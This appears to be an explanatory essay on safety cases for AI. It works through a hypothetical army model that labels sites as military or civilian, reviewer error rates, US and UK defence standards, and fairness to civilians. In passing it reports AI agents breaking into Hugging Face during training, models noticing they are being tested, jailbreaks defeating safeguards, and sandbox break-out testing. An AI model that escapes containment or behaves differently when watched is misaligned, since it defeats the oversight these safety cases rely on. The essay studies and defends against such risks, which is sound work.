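If reviewers catch only 80 per cent of the model's mistakes, 20 wrong labels a month reach the planners. That is 0.2 per cent of 10,000, the same error rate as labelling by hand, so the intelligence branch loses all the improvement it claimed. But the adviser then has two and a half times as many mistakes to object to as before the army used the model.

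If the army hires no more reviewers, the current ones could quite plausibly catch only 80 per cent of mistakes, because they will have less than half as much time for each label. To get back to eight mistakes a month at the new pace, they would have to catch 92 per cent, more than they did before. The army can measure how many they catch by planting 200 known mistakes among the model's labels. Reviewers who catch 90 per cent should find about 180 of them, and reviewers who catch 80 per cent about 160, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

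### Safety cases for frontier models

Most work on safety cases for frontier AI concerns what a model could do in the wrong hands or out of its developer's control. Goemans and colleagues, from GovAI and the UK AI Safety Institute, wrote a template for arguing that a model adds no unacceptable cyber risk because it isn't capable enough. The developer first describes the easiest ways the model could help with serious harm. For example, it might let someone without cyber training attack a power station as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer then tests the model on tasks that require the same skills. If the model can't help with the easiest attacks, it probably can't help with harder ones.

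Developers can no longer make this argument for their strongest models. Mythos Preview completed both of the institute's simulated attacks, so Anthropic has to argue instead that safeguards prevent misuse. But Anthropic also predicts that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which is a defeater for that argument.

The template's requirement to prepare for new kinds of attack has held up better. Nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that nobody has imagined, so the developer must produce evidence that it watches for new attacks after release, has a procedure for revising the safety case and can respond in time. The army could apply this to its site-flagging model by withdrawing it automatically if planted mistakes start getting through too often.

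It is harder to argue that a capable model is safe because it will behave as its developers intend. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sketches such an argument for models that learn to expose flaws in one another's answers. The paper concludes that developers need much better techniques before they can rely on arguments of this kind. It became the basis of the alignment section of the institute's research agenda.

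After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which showed that models can be dangerous before deployment, the company extended safety cases to training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

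The proposed guidelines cover how to train models not to cheat, how to contain them and how to monitor them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the measures. Developers would keep records of what agents do in storage that nobody can alter, and an alarm would pause a training run before a model did harm. They would also track whether models notice they are being tested, and set limits beyond which the run can't continue. Tracking this awareness addresses an undercutting defeater, because good behaviour in a test is poor evidence if the model knew it was a test.

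The guidelines don't cover deployment. An army that bought a model with a flawless safety case for training would know that the model hadn't escaped during training, but not how often it mistakes a school for a barracks.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. It no longer relies only on the sandbox, the sealed environment in which agents run, to contain them. It also trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the sandbox. This is a sensible response to a defeater that came true in July.

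The reviewers OpenAI names are an advisory group within the company and a committee of its foundation's board. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi judged that the September proposal would be a great improvement if the company fully carried it out, but didn't know whether it would be enough.

### How American and British forces handle the same task

Under the US standard MIL-STD-882, engineers rank each hazard by how bad it would be and how likely it is, and ask an official to accept whatever risk they can't remove. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a guide to the current edition, notes that engineers must also assess hazards from AI and autonomy. Under the Pentagon instruction quoted by NDIA (2014), a programme manager could accept medium and low risks, a more senior programme executive could accept serious risks, and the head of acquisition for the service or agency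 could accept high risks.

In the example, one hazard is that planners order a strike on a civilian building because the model labelled it military. Since people could die, this risk would rank as serious under the standard even if its probability were remote. The programme manager couldn't accept it alone, even if in a hurry.

There are two gaps, however. First, the standard scrutinizes software that acts by itself more closely than software that informs a person's decision. Engineers might therefore treat the model as a mere adviser, even though a hurried reviewer may do little more than approve its suggestions. Second, nobody represents the people who live near the sites. AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document* quotes the rule that a "user representative" must formally concur before officials accept a serious or high risk, but the user here is the command that wants the labels.

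How much of the standard applies also depends on the contract. ANSI's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* explains that if officials require the standard without naming particular tasks, only the definitions and general requirements are mandatory.

British forces make more use of safety cases as such. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 7* (2026) ties safety case reports, where a project needs them, to the points in the equipment's life when the project seeks approval, so a team can't easily put off making the safety argument until the system is in service.

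JSP 936 is the UK Ministry of Defence's main policy on AI. Its cover note, in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), calls for embracing AI "at pace" to keep a military edge, and gives equal importance to assuring Parliament and the public that the forces are adopting it safely and responsibly. AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)* lists the principles that projects must follow, which include human centricity and the mitigation of bias and harm. A British engineer who wanted to count harm to foreign civilians in a safety case could therefore cite JSP 936.

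The harm can still be hard to measure. Britain's Military Aviation Authority, which regulates military air safety, warns in *MAA RN 2025 04* (2025) that AI may create risks that are hard to quantify in a system's safety case. It can't yet prescribe a general solution without "architectural mitigation", which means designing the rest of the system so that the AI's mistakes do less harm. The army in the example could do this by checking every label against a separate list of schools and hospitals that the model can't edit.

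### Four cases for one model

The table shows how someone arguing from each view might write the case for the site-flagging model. The thresholds are invented.

| | Military advantage | Defenders first | Human and societal security | Common security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top claim** | Planners get a better picture of enemy forces in time to use it | The army finds its own exposed sites before a rival does | Civilians and the institutions they rely on are in no more danger than before | Neither side gets a new reason to strike first |
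| **Harms counted** | Missed threats, delay and the army's own losses | Theft of the model, and sites still exposed when the rival catches up | Deaths, injuries and the loss of homes, clinics or places of worship, whoever's they are | Fear of surprise attack, false alarms and a faster arms race |
| **Baseline** | Manual work while a rival uses AI | Both sides get such a model on the same day | The safest practical way to do the job | Both sides hold back |
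| **Threshold** | At most 0.2 per cent of labels wrong after review | 75 per cent of exposed sites hidden before the rival has a similar model | At most eight wrong labels a month, and no region worse off | No searches for weapons the rival needs in order to retaliate |
| **Evidence** | Tests on past pictures, and exercises with and without the model | How fast the army hides sites, and estimates of the rival's progress | Mistakes by region and type, and reports from people on the ground | Facts the rival can check for itself |
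| **Reviewer** | Military testers and a senior official | The developer and outside security testers | A body outside the chain of command that hears from people at risk | Inspectors whom both states accept |

If security means military advantage, the main benefit is coverage. Planners would get about 9,990 correct labels a month, up from 3,992. Two more mistakes may be acceptable if the extra sites include missile launchers that threaten the army's own troops, but the army gains little if most of them are empty sheds. The intelligence branch therefore needs evidence about which sites the analysts now miss, as well as how many.

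*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists comparative arguments among the ways to infer that a system is safe. These arguments depend heavily on the baseline. Both the intelligence branch and the adviser compared the model with manual work, but the army could also use the model on the same 4,000 sites a month. If reviewers still caught 90 per cent of mistakes, only four mistakes a month would get through. A safety case based on human security should use this baseline, because it separates the harm the model does from the harm of labelling more sites. If the army adopts the adviser's limit of eight mistakes, it can label up to 8,000 sites a month when reviewers catch 90 per cent of mistakes, but only 4,000 when they catch 80 per cent.

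If the safety case rests on putting defenders first, the army would use the model to search pictures of its own bases. A rival with a similar model could find any fuel depot that the army has failed to hide, so the army's engineers should look first. If the rival is six months behind and the engineers hide half of the remaining exposed sites every three months, they will hide 75 per cent in time, according to the formula for a head start. A false alarm now wastes an afternoon's work, while a missed depot could be disastrous if the rival's model finds it. The army would therefore want a model that flags too much, which is the opposite of what the adviser wants when the same model looks for targets abroad.

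In a case based on common security, better accuracy can count against the model. Suppose some of the sites are hiding places for a rival's mobile nuclear missiles. The more accurately the model finds them, the more reason the rival has to fear a surprise attack that would leave it unable to retaliate, and in a crisis it might launch first. The army could promise not to search for those missiles, but the rival would want proof. That would be hard to give, because engineers need only an afternoon to change what a model searches for.

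AI companies face a similar problem, since a company that holds back alone falls behind. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are good enough before building anything more powerful. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI said one reason for common standards was that its own pause in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that the company has also asked governments to agree on how to measure AI capabilities and how serious an incident must be before it is reported. If two states count incidents differently, they could exchange safety cases and learn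 little from them. But OpenAI doesn't want such standards to lead automatically to licences or compulsory reviews, so a state that didn't trust a rival's company would still have nobody to appeal to.

### Who benefits and who bears the risk

A total of ten mistakes could still be distributed very unfairly. Suppose a fifth of the sites are in a poor rural province, and the model mislabels more of them because the buildings there look unlike any in its training data. It gets 4 per cent of labels wrong there and 0.25 per cent everywhere else, for an average of 1 per cent. Human analysts get 2 per cent wrong in both places, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of all mistakes.

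| | Sites a month, by hand | Mistakes that get through | Sites a month, with the model | Mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural province | 800 | 1.6 | 2,000 | 8 |
| Everywhere else | 3,200 | 6.4 | 8,000 | 2 |
| Total | 4,000 | 8 | 10,000 | 10 |

The model makes most people safer, because the mistakes that could hurt them fall by more than two-thirds. In the province, however, those mistakes rise fivefold, and the share of labels that are wrong also doubles, from 0.2 to 0.4 per cent. The intelligence branch's statement that each label is twice as reliable is therefore true on average but not in the province.

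In 2023 Zoe Porter, Ibrahim Habli and colleagues at the University of York proposed a kind of safety case called an ethical assurance argument. Its top claim is that using a system is ethically acceptable for its purpose and setting. The writer supports this claim under four principles: the system should do people good, do them no unjustified harm, leave them enough control over their own lives, and distribute the benefits and burdens fairly. Transparency supports all four, since nobody can judge the other claims without information.

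The paper's example was a self-driving taxi service. For the site-flagging model, the army would list the groups it affects, including its soldiers, its own citizens and the people of the province, and write down what each stands to gain and lose. It would then have to argue that the whole distribution is fair. Adding up everyone's gains and losses wouldn't show this, because the soldiers get most of the benefit and the people of the province bear most of the extra risk.

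The "BIG argument", which Habli and other York researchers published in 2025, fits this ethical reasoning into a full safety case. The letters stand for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case addresses safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case connects those concerns with the engineering of the whole system, so the army would have to examine its reviewers and its list of schools as well as the model. A grounded case uses older safety engineering practices, such as stating the context and taking more care when the danger is greater. The researchers intend the argument to cover both general-purpose and narrow models.

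This differs from the template by Goemans and colleagues, who leave benefits out of the analysis. They assume that someone else has already weighed benefits against risks and decided how much risk is acceptable. This keeps engineers from deciding who should bear a risk, which they have no special authority to do. But if nobody else has decided, as is the case for military AI, the documents don't address the question at all. The York approach at least requires the writer to answer it where others can object.

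The York approach is harder to apply in war. A taxi company can offer the people it endangers a better service or a lower fare, but an army usually gives nothing to people who live near an enemy's bases, and it may be unable to ask them what they would accept. A more useful test than whether the risk is distributed fairly is whether the army puts more risk on one group of civilians than its purpose requires. Arguably no distribution of risk in war is fair, in which case every wartime safety case would fail a fairness test. The army in the example fails the more useful test because it could keep labelling the province by hand.

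### Can outsiders review a secret case?

Much of the evidence for the site-flagging model would be secret, including the pictures, the test sites and perhaps the error rates. Some governments also keep their methods of assessing risk secret. The second part of JSP 936, which contains the British toolkit for assessing ethical risks, was not available to the public, according to the *Supporting Resources* page of a project made with the ministry's laboratory. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the White House doesn't plan to publish the details of its framework for evaluating the cyber risks of frontier models.

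Semafor's columnist, Reed, raises the objection that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods. He answers that there isn't much to hide yet, because the science is young and the tests mainly give the government early notice of what is coming. Early notice could help with cyber operations, which a government would want to keep private anyway. This is a fair defence of keeping results secret, but if the methods are immature, outside experts are the people most likely to find their flaws.

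An independent reviewer must have access to the evidence, be skilled enough to judge it and have no stake in the answer. None of this requires publishing the evidence. Officials can give security clearances to outside engineers, as they already do for auditors. The UK Ministry of Defence has consulted an ethics panel about putting JSP 936 into practice, according to its *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024). UK Defence Journal reports that each of the ministry's major organisations has also appointed a senior officer to oversee compliance. Those officers have access, but they work for the organisations they oversee. The panel only gives advice, so it can't stop a project.

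Civilian proposals also often give reviewers no power to block deployment. thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* quotes OpenAI's view that the role of CAISI, the US government's testing centre, should be to evaluate the most capable models and recommend changes, "not to approve or block deployments". The policy analyst Dean Ball supports mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency because he fears that secret tests could turn into a licensing system that nobody voted for. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body by early 2027. It could compare safety cases across companies, but its founders would be among the companies it reviews.

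Some of the best defeaters come from people who will never have a clearance, which is the harder problem with secrecy. A teacher in the province knows that the building beside the old depot is now a school. If she can't find out that a model has labelled it military, she can't correct the label. The army could partly solve this by letting aid organisations and local officials submit lists of schools, clinics and shelters without telling them how it uses the lists. It could also publish the top claim, the threshold, the reviewer's name and a yearly count of the mistakes discovered later.

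These arrangements don't help much with common security, because there the safety case has to convince the rival. The army can't let Chinese or Russian inspectors examine a targeting model without revealing what the model can and can't find. It could perhaps show them which units have the model, or let them watch an exercise, but neither would prove much about how the army would use the model in a crisis.

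### Can one case serve several views?

Most of the work is the same for all four cases, because each requires estimates of how often the model is wrong and how many mistakes the reviewers catch, and an account of what might undermine those estimates. An army could therefore collect one body of evidence and write a separate top claim, baseline and threshold for each view. The template by Goemans and colleagues allows this because it takes the acceptable level of risk from outside the case, so two institutions could supply different levels.

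The army would have to collect the evidence with the most demanding reader in mind. If its testers record only the average error rate, nobody can find out afterwards that the mistakes are concentrated in one province. Recording the region and the kind of mistake for each of the 5,000 test sites takes little extra work, since the testers are already examining them. If the province supplied a fifth of the test sites, the model would make about 40 of its 50 mistakes there, which would be easy to see in a table.

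Sharing evidence won't remove every conflict. A commander who wants to find a rival's missile launchers and a diplomat who wants the rival to feel safe disagree about whether the model should look for the launchers at all. Better measurements would only make that disagreement clearer. A single document written to satisfy both would probably hide the conflict by leaving the launchers out of the stated context.

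The dispute between the intelligence branch and the adviser is easier to settle. Suppose the army keeps labelling the province by hand, at 800 sites a month, and uses the model on the 8,000 sites elsewhere. About 3.6 mistakes a month would get through if reviewers caught 90 per cent of all mistakes, and 5.6 if they caught only 80 per cent of the model's. Both figures are below the eight that get through now, and no region would be worse off. The planners would get labels for 8,800 sites, more than twice as many as today, though 1,200 fewer than the intelligence branch first proposed.
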